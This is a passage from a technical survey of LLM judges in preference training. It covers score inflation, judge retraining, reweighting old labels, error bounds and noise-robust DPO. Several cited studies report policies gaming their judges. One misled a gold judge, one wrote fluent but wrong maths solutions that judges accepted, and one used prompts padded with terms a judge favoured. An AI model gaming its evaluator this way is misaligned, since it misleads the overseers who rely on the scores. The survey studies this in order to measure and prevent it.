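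*Pairwise error on current answers* is the share of the current policy's answer pairs on which the judge's label disagrees with the reference. It can rise without inflation. If the policy starts writing two nearly identical answers to each prompt, the judge may be close to guessing which is better, even though its average score is accurate.

A judge's pairwise error could climb towards 50% while its accepted error rate stays at 10%, if it has low confidence when it guesses between near-identical answers and so abstains on them. The bound may fail when the judge becomes confidently wrong, for example because the policy has learnt to write polished answers that contain a factual error.

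Gao and colleagues discuss several causes of inflation in the judge's score, two of which have different consequences for labels. If the judge's score is the gold score plus independent noise, optimisation favours answers whose noise happens to be high. When the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any rise in the judge's score is real. But the gold score still rises in this model, so such noise can't explain why it eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better in that data, and the judge keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. This would probably produce more wrong labels too, at least on pairs that differ in length.

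### Four rounds with a new judge in each

Wolf and colleagues tested whether retraining the judge solves the problem. Their policy had 410 million parameters. In each of the four rounds, they added gold labels for the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They ran eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

The best results came from pooling the labels of all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. With this setup, the gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. Wolf and colleagues show this in curves but don't quantify how much of the gap closed. In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's divergence exceeded about 200 nats, but by round four it stayed positive even at large divergences. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the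 fourth in every setting.

Pooling gave the judge a wider range of answers and also more labels, four times as many by round four as in round one. A single round's 1,000 instructions are few compared with Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 pairs. But fresh labels help even when their number doesn't grow, since judges that learnt only from the latest round's labels also did much better than the round-one judge, which had just as many.

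Combining the judges themselves helped less than pooling the labels. With judges of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters of all the judges so far was no better than using the latest judge alone. With judges of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, with a mean gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a point between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point led to steady improvement, but seeds that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

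Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting one long run into $k$ rounds, each with a new judge, would raise the final gold score by $b\,u\log k$. This predicted gain also flattens with more rounds. The second round adds $0.69\,b\,u$, the third $0.41\,b\,u$ and the fourth $0.29\,b\,u$. Wolf and colleagues' result does not confirm the formula, because the formula assumes that the policy continues from one round to the next, and in that setting their policy failed to recover.

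Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the judge's scores and the gold scores, after giving both the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions drifted apart again at large divergences. This is a finer measure than the mean, but it doesn't count wrong labels either. If the judge scores two answers 1 and 0 while the gold judge scores them 0 and 1, the distributions are identical but the judge's label is wrong.

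In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can also entrench a judge's errors. A policy is normally trained to maximise the current judge's score without accounting for how its answers will shape the next judge. It moves towards the current judge's blind spots, and the next judge learns from a dataset full of those answers. In their tests with small networks, the errors were particularly likely to persist when the judge was too small to represent the true preferences. They add a penalty for the influence of the policy's answers on the next judge, and report that this prevented alignment collapse in simulations and with a policy of about 1 billion parameters.

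The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Wolf and colleagues' judges improved even when they learnt only from the latest answers, as long as the policy restarted from the original model. The runs that carried the policy forward look more like the collapse Gauthier and colleagues describe. A developer who retrains the judge should probably restart the policy as well, or at least keep an early copy to return to.

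### Adapting the judge without new labels

Retraining in this way requires new labels in every round. Ackermann and colleagues avoided that by reweighting old ones. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabeled answers from the current policy. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model to predict the old preference labels while making its internal representations of old and new answers hard to tell apart. An extra output, called the critic, estimates the distance between the two sets of representations, and training adjusts the model to shrink it. The features that separate good old answers from bad ones should then separate the new ones too.

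One experiment tested DIAL during PPO on XSTest, a set of questions for checking whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The 2-billion-parameter policy trained on 227 prompts for 20 passes. After each pass, it answered every training prompt once, and DIAL adapted the judge to those answers. Over three seeds, the policy learnt faster than with a fixed judge and did better on questions it had not trained on.

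This result concerns the policy's behaviour, and Wu and Choudhury did not count the judge's errors in this experiment. They used another model to decide whether each answer complied or refused, then counted how often the policy had made the right choice. The policy's improvement suggests that the judge improved too, but the matching can also go wrong, because nothing forces good new answers to be matched with good old ones, a risk Wu and Choudhury mention. In preference training, if the policy now writes mostly friendly answers with mistakes, these could be matched to the friendly, accurate answers in the old data. The judge would then become more confident in the wrong labels. The developer would also need a new error bound after each pass.

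### Good agreement on a fixed test set

Developers usually choose a judge by its agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested whether this agreement predicts what happens in training. The gold judge was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The other judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the gold judge's scores. Some gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learnt from the gold judge's reasoning. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

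The table shows agreement on 738 fixed examples (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and the gold judge's evaluation of the policies late in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct score, with the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Low |
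| 4B, reasoning, learnt from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, learnt from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimisation, while training against the one with the lowest did not, at least by the gold judge's scores. Almost all the policies eventually received close to the top mark of 9 from the judge they trained against. With a larger direct-score judge, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell at every judge size, and a KL penalty did not prevent the fall either.

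The same contrast appeared with judges that compare two answers. On fixed pairs, an 8-billion-parameter judge that answered directly agreed with the gold judge 90.0% of the time, and one that reasoned first agreed 94.8% of the time. The direct judge's 10% error rate would satisfy the developer in the running example, yet the policy trained against it overoptimised severely. Agreement on fixed pairs does not show how many of that policy's later pairs the judge mislabelled, and neither does an error bound from round one.

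### When the policy misleads the gold judge too

The high gold scores in the table do not mean that the answers were good. Liu and colleagues discovered only by reading the answers of one of these policies that it had learnt to mislead the gold judge. The same policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against an established model on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

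This weakens every study that uses a model as its reference, but it makes rising gold scores harder to interpret than falling ones. A gold score that falls while the judge's score rises is good evidence of overoptimisation, whereas a rising gold score can mean either that the answers have improved or that the judge and the gold judge share a weakness. Shared weaknesses are likely in the studies by Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues, because the judges were trained on the gold judge's labels. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that closer imitation makes the problem worse. In their study, the policies that scored well with the gold judge were those trained against judges that had been trained on its reasoning.

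Measuring a judge against a gold judge can understate its error rate, because errors the two share count as correct labels. Suppose that on the accepted pairs, both disagree with people 12% of the time, only the judge does 5% of the time, and only the gold judge does 3% of the time. The judge's true error rate is 17%, but measured against the gold judge it is 8%, so the judge would seem to meet a 10% target. The developer can guard against this by having people label a random sample of the final policy's pairs. With 100 labels, a nine-point gap would usually show.

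Gao and colleagues warned that reward models may be too similar to each other for the design to transfer to people. They also pointed out that annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, so human labels are also an imperfect reference.

A score can lose its meaning even when the policy's parameters don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that review contracts. A second model repeatedly rewrites their instructions and keeps the versions that a judge scores highest. One judge compared an agent's explanation of a problem with a human reviewer's. The pass rate on explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified problems no more precisely than before. The rewritten instructions had made it fill its explanations with terms that the judge favoured.

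In the same project, Wahi tuned a judge of code quality until it matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of 15 code directories, but it matched on only 51.9% of all 54. This gap is a reason to keep calibration pairs out of any work on the judge's prompt. The evidence is thin because it comes from one developer's field report, with single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories. Still, the rise to 80% is a clear case of mean score inflation without reinforcement learning.

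### Errors on the current policy's answers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to tracking a judge's error rate through training. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A fixed judge received the problem and one solution, and its confidence that the answer was correct was the reward. Correctness was measured against an answer key, which the policy could not influence. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, and then recorded how many wrong answers it accepted. The table shows seven of the twelve combinations.

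| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 36% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% |

The share rose in all twelve combinations. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a single mistake. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. No combination raised the policy's accuracy on test problems by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge was at least part of the problem. The smaller policy made no clear gain with either reward.

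Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less, and within a model family, larger judges were fooled less than smaller ones. But three judges in the table that accepted 27% or 28% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at the start accepted 76%, 86% and 89% by the end. Testing a judge before training therefore gives a developer only a rough idea of how many wrong answers it will accept later.

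The errors grew at distances that preference training easily reaches. The 3B judge accepted about half of the smaller policy's wrong answers once that policy had moved 5 to 7 nats per answer. The 7B judge accepted 45% of the larger policy's wrong answers at 14 to 16 nats. By comparison, the policy in the DPO run discussed earlier moved roughly 8 nats for a 100-token answer. Wang used no KL penalty and trained on every verdict, so a more careful run might have a lower error rate at the same distance.

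### What happens to the accepted error rate

Wang reports the percentage of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The accepted error rate is the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong, so it also depends on how many wrong answers the policy writes. With the 7B judge and the 1.5B policy, about half of the sampled answers were wrong early in training. If the judge accepted 22% of those and 80% of the correct ones, about 21% of the accepted answers were wrong. Around step 110, the judge accepted roughly 54% of the wrong answers, but only 28% of the samples were wrong. If it still accepted 80% of the correct ones, the accepted error rate was again about 21%, because the drop in wrong answers offset the judge's higher rate of accepting them.

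The 3B judge and the 0.5B policy did much worse. On test problems, the judge accepted 57% of answers before training and 91% at step 150, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, at least 42% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start and at least 73% at the end. So the accepted error rate can rise steeply as the policy trains against the judge, but it can also stay level while the judge gets worse.

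These calculations only approximate what would happen to a preference judge that can abstain. Wang's judge had to assess every answer, whereas a preference judge can abstain on pairs where its confidence is low. It also compares two answers from the same policy, which may share the flaw that causes its errors. I still expect abstention to give limited protection, because the optimiser favours answers that the judge scores highly, including those it is confidently wrong about.

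None of these experiments sets an acceptance threshold on pairs and counts the wrong labels accepted in each round, with either people or a gold judge as the reference. Wolf and colleagues' design could measure this with only a small addition. At the start of each round, their gold judge labels new pairs from a policy that has just trained against the previous judge. Running the previous judge on the same pairs would give its pairwise error rate, and applying a threshold to its confidence would give the error rate among the labels it accepts. People could then label a few hundred of the accepted pairs to show how many errors the two judges share.

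## Do old human labels still predict judge errors on new answers?

A developer can reweight old human labels instead of collecting new ones if two assumptions hold. The old policy must have written enough answers like those the new policy writes (overlap), and people shown the same prompt and the same two answers must still prefer the same one (stability). Overlap quickly becomes too small, at around one nat of KL divergence per answer between the two policies. Preferences for a given pair may well be stable, but many practical methods make the stronger assumption that the judge's error rate at a given confidence stays the same.

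### How many labels remain after reweighting

The *effective sample size*, which appeared earlier in the bound for kernel mean matching, is calculated from the weights:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The five calibration pairs in the earlier example of weighted conformal prediction had weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. The weights sum to 5 and their squares sum to 6.5, so the effective sample size is 5²/6.5, or about 3.8 pairs.

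To see how the number falls as a policy moves, suppose again that the logarithm of the probability ratio for one answer is normally distributed over the old policy's answers, with variance $v$. The ratio averages 1 over those answers, so its logarithm must average $-v/2$. The square of the ratio then averages $e^v$, so $n$ labels on single answers count as $n\,e^{-v}$. Over the new policy's answers the logarithm averages $v/2$, which is the KL divergence $K$, so $n\,e^{-v}$ equals $n\,e^{-2K}$. A pair's weight is the product of two such ratios, which doubles the variance of the logarithm, so $n$ labelled pairs count as $n\,e^{-4K}$.

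| KL per answer (nats) | 1,000 single answers count as | 1,000 pairs count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 980 | 961 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 670 |
| 0.5 | 368 | 135 |
| 1 | 135 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | less than 1 |

At 1 nat, a developer needs about 5,500 old pairs to match 100 new ones. At 8 nats, the rough estimate given earlier for a DPO run, the developer would need about 80 trillion old pairs to match a single new one.

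Real weights can be better or worse than the normal model predicts. If a policy learns to write what used to be the best of its six attempts, as scored by a reward model, it moves by 0.96 nats, but no answer becomes more than six times as likely. A thousand old pairs then count as 93, while the normal model gives 22. Old pairs count for less when the policy moves unevenly across prompts. If it doesn't move on half of the prompts and moves by 2 nats on the other half, the average is still 1 nat, but 1,000 pairs count as less than one because a few pairs from the second half carry nearly all the weight.

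An effective sample size calculated from the existing labels can also be far too optimistic. In the earlier example, the new policy behaves as before 95% of the time and otherwise writes one answer that the old policy would never have produced. Every calibration pair has the same weight, 0.90, so the effective sample size is 100% of the number of labels. Yet one new pair in ten contains an answer that the old labels give no information about. The only sign of this is that the weights average 0.90 instead of 1, and the common practice of rescaling them to average 1 removes it.

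For a judge that can abstain, only the accepted pairs enter the estimated error rate. Suppose 250 of 500 calibration pairs pass the threshold, each with a weight of 1. Of the other 250, ten have a weight of 25 and the rest have a weight of zero. The effective sample size of the whole set is about 38, but the error rate is still estimated from 250 equally weighted pairs. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Certify or Refuse*, in one family of 640 simulated shifts. The number of labels their method needed closely followed a measure of weight concentration among accepted items (a rank correlation of 0.94) and was almost unrelated to the overall effective sample size (0.03). A developer should therefore calculate effective sample size on accepted pairs alone.

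### Five policies and 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on real language models. They wanted to rank five policies by the average quality of their answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5 also scored every answer, and its scores served as the gold reference in place of human labels.

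They compared two ways of using labels on the base policy's answers. The weighted method reweights those answers by how likely each other policy is to write them. In the direct method, each policy writes new answers and the cheap judge scores them. A conversion learnt from the labelled base answers then turns the judge's score and the answer's length into an expected GPT-5 score. The table shows how often each method put two policies in the right order, averaged over sample sizes, numbers of GPT-5 labels and 50 random seeds.

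| Method | Correctly ordered pairs of policies |
|---|---|
| Old answers, raw weights | 38% |
| Old answers, stabilised weights | 47% |
| Fresh answers, judge's raw scores | 91% |
| Fresh answers, converted scores | 94% |

Guessing would give 50%. Most of the improvement came from the fresh answers, since even the judge's raw scores ranked them well. Converting the scores mattered more for the size of the estimates than for the ranking. With raw scores, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, but with converted scores and a bootstrap correction they did so about 95% of the time. Four of the ten comparisons involve the deliberately bad policy, which makes 94% easier to reach and the weighted methods' failure more striking.

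With raw weights, the effective sample size for the three policies that differed from the base was only 0.4% to 0.7%, or 20 to 35 of the 4,961 answers. For the clone, it was 26%, when it should have been 100% because the same model with the same prompt gives every answer the same probability. Landesberg and Narayan obtained the probabilities by sending finished answers back through a commercial service. They suspect the shortfall came from differences in how the service splits text into tokens, random variation between calls, and rounding errors that add up over a long answer. For pairs, this much noise in both answers would reduce the effective sample size to about 7% even if the policy had not changed. A developer who runs both policies on its own machines should be able to avoid much of this noise, and can check by scoring the same answers twice, which takes little compute.

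### Why a high effective sample size did not help

Stabilisation replaces each raw weight with one that depends only on the judge's score. It fits one set of weights that rises with the score and another that falls, then blends them to keep the variance low. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, but the ranking was still no better than guessing.

This is partly because nearly equal weights put each policy's estimate close to the base policy's average, so the order of the estimates carries little information. The typical error of the estimates still fell from 0.160 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as low as with fresh answers. That calculation left out the unhelpful policy, and the remaining policies probably differed little in quality. Ackermann and colleagues' flattened weights also pull the estimates toward the base policy's average, which makes their order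 less informative.

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure through coverage. For each policy, they define its typical answers as those it finds least surprising per token, with the cut-off set so that 90% of its own answers qualify. The base policy's answers qualified 80% of the time for the clone, 49% for the changed system prompt, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the larger model. If the new policy puts a share $a$ of its answers in such a region and the old policy a share $b$, the standard error of any weighted estimate from $n$ old answers is at least

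$$\frac{\sigma\, a}{\sqrt{b\,n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest spread of the labels for a given answer in the region, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the old policy covers the region compared with the new one. For the three changed policies, they put the resulting increase in the standard error at between 24 and 61 times.

Rare visits to the region explain only a small part of this. For the larger model, they contribute a factor of $0.9/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 2, to the total of 24. The rest comes from $1+\chi^2$, the average squared weight within the region. So stabilisation leaves the true weights concentrated on a few answers, but the calculated effective sample size no longer reflects this.

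These policies differ in other ways than policies from successive rounds of preference training do, and a short round may change a policy less than a new system prompt does. But the experiment had ten times as many old answers as the running example has pairs (500), and it weighted single answers, which is easier than weighting pairs.

### The same confidence with more errors

Weights based on the judge's score are attractive because they vary little, but they can be wrong even when the weights on full pairs are right.

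Suppose the judge assigns a confidence of 0.85 to each of 600 calibration pairs. In 500 of them, one answer is clearly better, and the judge is right 95% of the time. In the other 100, one answer is friendly but contains a factual slip, and the judge is right only 65% of the time. It makes 25 errors on the clear pairs and 35 on the others, for an overall error rate of 10%. After four rounds of training, the policy writes friendly answers with factual slips more often, and pairs containing one now make up two-thirds of the pairs with this confidence. The judge and the human preferences for any given pair have not changed.

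Weights based on the full pair correct for this. Clear pairs get a weight of 0.4 and pairs with a slip get 4, so the weighted errors are $25 \times 0.4 + 35 \times 4 = 150$ out of 600, or 25%. But if a confidence of 0.85 is as common as before, weights based on confidence alone are all 1 and the estimate stays at 10%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that, under covariate shift, weighting the old data recovers the average of any loss on the new distribution, provided the old data cover the new and the weights are exact and computed from the complete input. The loss may depend on the judge's score, but the weights must still account for the rest of the input.

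If the labels for a given input can change, no choice of weights helps. Afrin and Shihab prove that without new labels or some limit on how the labels may change, every method of correcting a judge's confidence is off by at least 25 percentage points in some case. For example, if a group of answers might be right either half the time or always, any stated confidence is at least 25 points from one of those two rates. In preference training, a change of annotators could change the labels in this way.

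### Which error rates have to stay fixed

Another approach uses no weights. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that marks single answers as correct or incorrect. They distinguish the probability of the judge's verdict given the human label from the probability of the human label given the verdict. An accepted error rate measures the second probability.

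Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, it accepts 60% of all answers, and a quarter of the accepted ones are wrong. If 80% are correct, it accepts 78%, and only 8% of those are wrong. An error rate measured in one case would be badly wrong for the other, even though the judge behaves identically in both. If the verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, the developer can calculate the share of correct answers from the observed acceptance rate. An acceptance rate of 78% implies that $(0.78 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30)$, or 80%, of answers are correct, and the error rate follows without new labels.

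Landesberg and Narayan tested this correction by changing the balance of labels in the calibration set while leaving the test set as it was. The correction's average error stayed below 0.007, whereas their own conversion of scores was off by as much as 0.14. The correction assumes that only the balance of labels differs between the two sets, which was true in this test.

The assumption is much less plausible when the policy changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judges mark biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge's score was the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of incorrect answers it accepted, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but a correction that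 used the same judge error rates for both models estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Wang's training runs in the previous section also violate the assumption, because the judge accepted far more of the policy's wrong answers after training than before.

Correcting for changes in the balance of labels has no effect on preference pairs if the developer shuffles the order of the two answers, because people then prefer the first one half of the time in every round. Any change in the judge's error rate must then come from a change in how often it errs for each human label. Assuming that those rates stay fixed therefore means assuming that the overall error rate stays fixed.

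### Testing the old labels with a few new ones

Landesberg and Narayan propose collecting 50 to 200 fresh reference labels for each new policy and checking whether the scores predicted from old labels are right on average. The clone, the changed system prompt and the larger model passed this audit. The unhelpful policy failed because GPT-5's scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065, a bias that could also affect self-rewarding training, in which a model judges its own answers.

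The three passes suggest that a judge's scores can mean the same thing across ordinary models. None of the five policies had trained against the judge, so the passes are weaker evidence about policies that have. The judge and the reference also came from the same company and may share weaknesses that an audit against human labels would reveal.

An error bound can also fail while the judge's average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the judge had a confidence of 0.9 on half of the old pairs and was right on 90% of them, and had a confidence of 0.6 on the other half and was right on 60%. If those accuracies become 80% and 70%, the average is still 75%, so the judge passes an audit of the average. But if the judge accepts only the more confident half, its error rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. To audit the bound, the developer has to label new pairs that the judge accepted. With 100 such labels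 and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the audit can catch a doubling but will often miss a rise to 14%. Detecting smaller increases reliably takes the hundreds of labels per round calculated in the section on new labels.

### What a required acceptance rate costs

A judge can always keep its error rate low by abstaining on nearly everything, but then training gets hardly any labels. Liu, Qiao and colleagues study methods that must either guarantee an error rate of at most $\alpha$ and an acceptance rate of at least $c$ on the new distribution, or certify nothing. The methods can use $n$ labelled items from the old distribution and $m$ unlabelled items from the new one.

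Let $c^*$ be the highest acceptance rate at which the error rate can still meet the target, and let $s = c^* - c$ be the room to spare. With exact weights below a fixed cap, and leaving out constants and logarithms, certification takes

$$n \approx \frac{c}{(\kappa s)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \approx \frac{c}{s^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the amount by which the error rate on the last items admitted exceeds $\alpha$. For example, a judge might be able to accept at most 60% of pairs at a 10% error rate, and be wrong on 30% of the pairs near that limit, so that $\kappa = 0.2$. Asking for an acceptance rate of 50% instead of 40% then multiplies the number of old labels by five. Asking for 55% multiplies it by 22. The unlabelled pairs cost a developer almost nothing, because the new policy can write as many as needed.

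Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, no method works for every shift within that limit, however much data it has. The proof covers limits of 2 or more, with the target error rate and the required acceptance rate both at one half. Any method that rarely certifies wrongly must then often fail to certify in some case where certification would be correct, even with a margin of a quarter of all items.

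If a judge is wrong on half of the old pairs, then with weights of up to 2, the new distribution could consist entirely of pairs like those it got wrong or entirely of pairs like those it got right. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so connecting the new unlabelled pairs to the old labelled ones requires some assumption about which pairs resemble each other.

This result applies when the weights have to be estimated, for instance because the prompts have changed, but not when a developer can calculate them exactly. The usual solution is to sort inputs into a few groups in advance and assume that the weight is constant within each group. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method with exact weights certified 583 and one that estimated group weights certified 8, with no violations by either. The two methods also differ in other details, so the gap is not all due to estimation. In one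 setting, reliable certification required 16,384 samples with exact weights and 1,048,576 with estimated ones. A method that used its estimates without a safety margin certified all 1,024 settings and significantly violated its guarantee in 662.

Weighting can fail even when human preferences have not changed. Afrin and Shihab list three other possible causes: old data that do not cover the new, badly estimated weights, and too few samples. They transferred corrections to judges' confidence between eight kinds of task, using weights estimated from the words in the questions. The weighting worked on shifts they constructed but failed on real tasks, and they attribute the failure to how the method represented the text. Refitting a simple correction on 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a correction carried over from the old task. Sixteen labels can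 improve a judge's stated confidence, but they are too few to certify a 10% error rate.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues also tried their method on real question answering. The labelled questions came from SQuAD, based on Wikipedia, and the new ones from NewsQA, based on news articles. To be certified, a model had to answer at least 60% of the new questions, with at most 10% of those answers wrong. The method never certified either model in 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels the method had not used suggest that this was correct, because at a 10% error rate Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Better weights or more old labels would not have helped, because the models' confidence did not separate enough right answers from wrong ones. The plug-in method nevertheless certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, with an actual error rate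 of 28%.

Reweighting old labels assumes that the new answers come from a definite distribution. A frozen policy provides one, and a developer can recalculate the weights whenever the policy changes. But *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) points out that weights on inputs cannot correct a change in how a model scores the same input, as can happen when a company updates a prompted judge without notice. It also points out that there is no density ratio to estimate when the people supplying the inputs can change them in response to the model, as when users adapt their requests to what it lets through. In both cases, even perfectly reweighted old labels can misrepresent the current situation.

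## Does a valid error bound protect the trained policy?

The trained policy may still be bad even if the bound stays valid in every round. The bound limits how many accepted labels disagree with people, but it doesn't control whether the wrong labels share a pattern or which pairs go unlabeled, and both affect what the policy learns.

### Random flips and a consistent bias

Suppose two judges each mislabel 5% of accepted pairs. The first flips labels at random. The second is wrong only when one answer is plain and accurate and the other is friendly but contains a factual error. In these pairs, which make up 5% of the total, people prefer the accurate answer, but the judge always picks the friendly one.

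If people prefer answer A with probability $P$ under the Bradley-Terry model, random flips at rate $p$ change the probability that the label favours A to

$$P' = (1-p)P + p(1-P) = \tfrac12 + (1-2p)\big(P - \tfrac12\big)$$

Flipping each label with probability $p$ multiplies every preference's distance from one half by $1-2p$. At a 5% flip rate, a preference of 80% becomes 77% and one of 99% becomes 94%. As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the labels still favor the better answer. The policy learns the right order, though less strongly, and more labels make that order clearer.

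On the affected pairs, the second judge never favours the accurate answer. The policy therefore learns the wrong order, and more labels strengthen this error. DPO's loss on these pairs keeps falling as the policy favours the friendly answer more strongly, so only the end of training or the influence of other pairs stops that preference from growing.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF before training a model with 2.8 billion parameters, to compare random errors with errors that favour shorter answers. They measured how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. DPO scored 63.3% with clean labels, 62.3% with 10% of labels flipped at random, and 51.7% with 10% flipped to favour shorter answers. The size of the drop from length-based flips is uncertain, since DPO scored 54.3% at a higher rate of them, but both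 length-based results are far below the result for random flips.

Consistent errors can do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded labels, which also record how much better one answer is. A systematic shift in the grades hardly changed accuracy, while random noise reduced it. Such a shift probably changes the winning margin more often than the winner. The dangerous errors are those that reverse the winner and correlate with a feature the policy can learn to produce.

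Random label flips also harm the policy at higher flip rates. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports that a DPO policy won 85.4% of comparisons with its starting model when trained on the original labels, 80.4% when 20% of the labels were flipped, and 69.8% when 40% were flipped. At the 5% or 10% that a certificate allows, the drop in win rate should be small.

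### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for random flips at a known rate $\epsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, writes the corrected loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+, y^-) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-, y^+)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y^+, y^-)$ is the DPO loss with the label as given and $\mathcal{L}(y^-, y^+)$ the loss with the label reversed. In the first section's example, the loss after the update was 0.640 with the right label, and it would have been 0.750 with the wrong one. At a 5% flip rate, the corrected values are 0.634 and 0.756. Their average, with 5% of labels wrong, is 0.640 again, so the flips no longer bias the loss. The price is a larger estimation error, by a factor of the order of $1/(1-2\epsilon)$. That is 1.25 at a 10% flip rate and infinite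 at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

A certified error rate could supply an upper limit for $\epsilon$, but the correction assumes that every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped. The biased judge mislabels all the affected pairs. At the start of training, the corrected loss pushes the policy towards the wrong answers 11% harder than ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues saw a similar failure with Dr. DPO, another method designed for noisy labels. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length, it did worse than ordinary DPO, in one case scoring 49.2% against 54.3%.

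Other methods try to find the wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to every label that matches the model's own ranking of the responses and adjusts only those that don't. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the resulting policy was preferred to one trained with DPO on clean labels. This method should work less well against a consistent bias, because the rankings of a model that has learnt the bias will match the wrong labels.

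Cho and colleagues' own method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is fragile under a small change to the model's parameters. It outperformed the alternatives under both kinds of flip, but it only roughly separated right labels from wrong ones. With 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were wrong, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth.

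*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) makes no assumption about which labels are wrong. Reversing a label changes the DPO loss by exactly $\beta$ times the bracket in its formula. In a log-linear model, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount because that bracket is linear in the parameters. The method removes the $K$ pairs with the most influence and bounds the remaining damage for every set of up to $K$ flips, including flips caused by a consistent bias. In the running example, a $K$ based on a certificate would be about 500 out of 5,000, plus a margin for chance. Removing that many influential pairs also discards correct labels, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a full language model.

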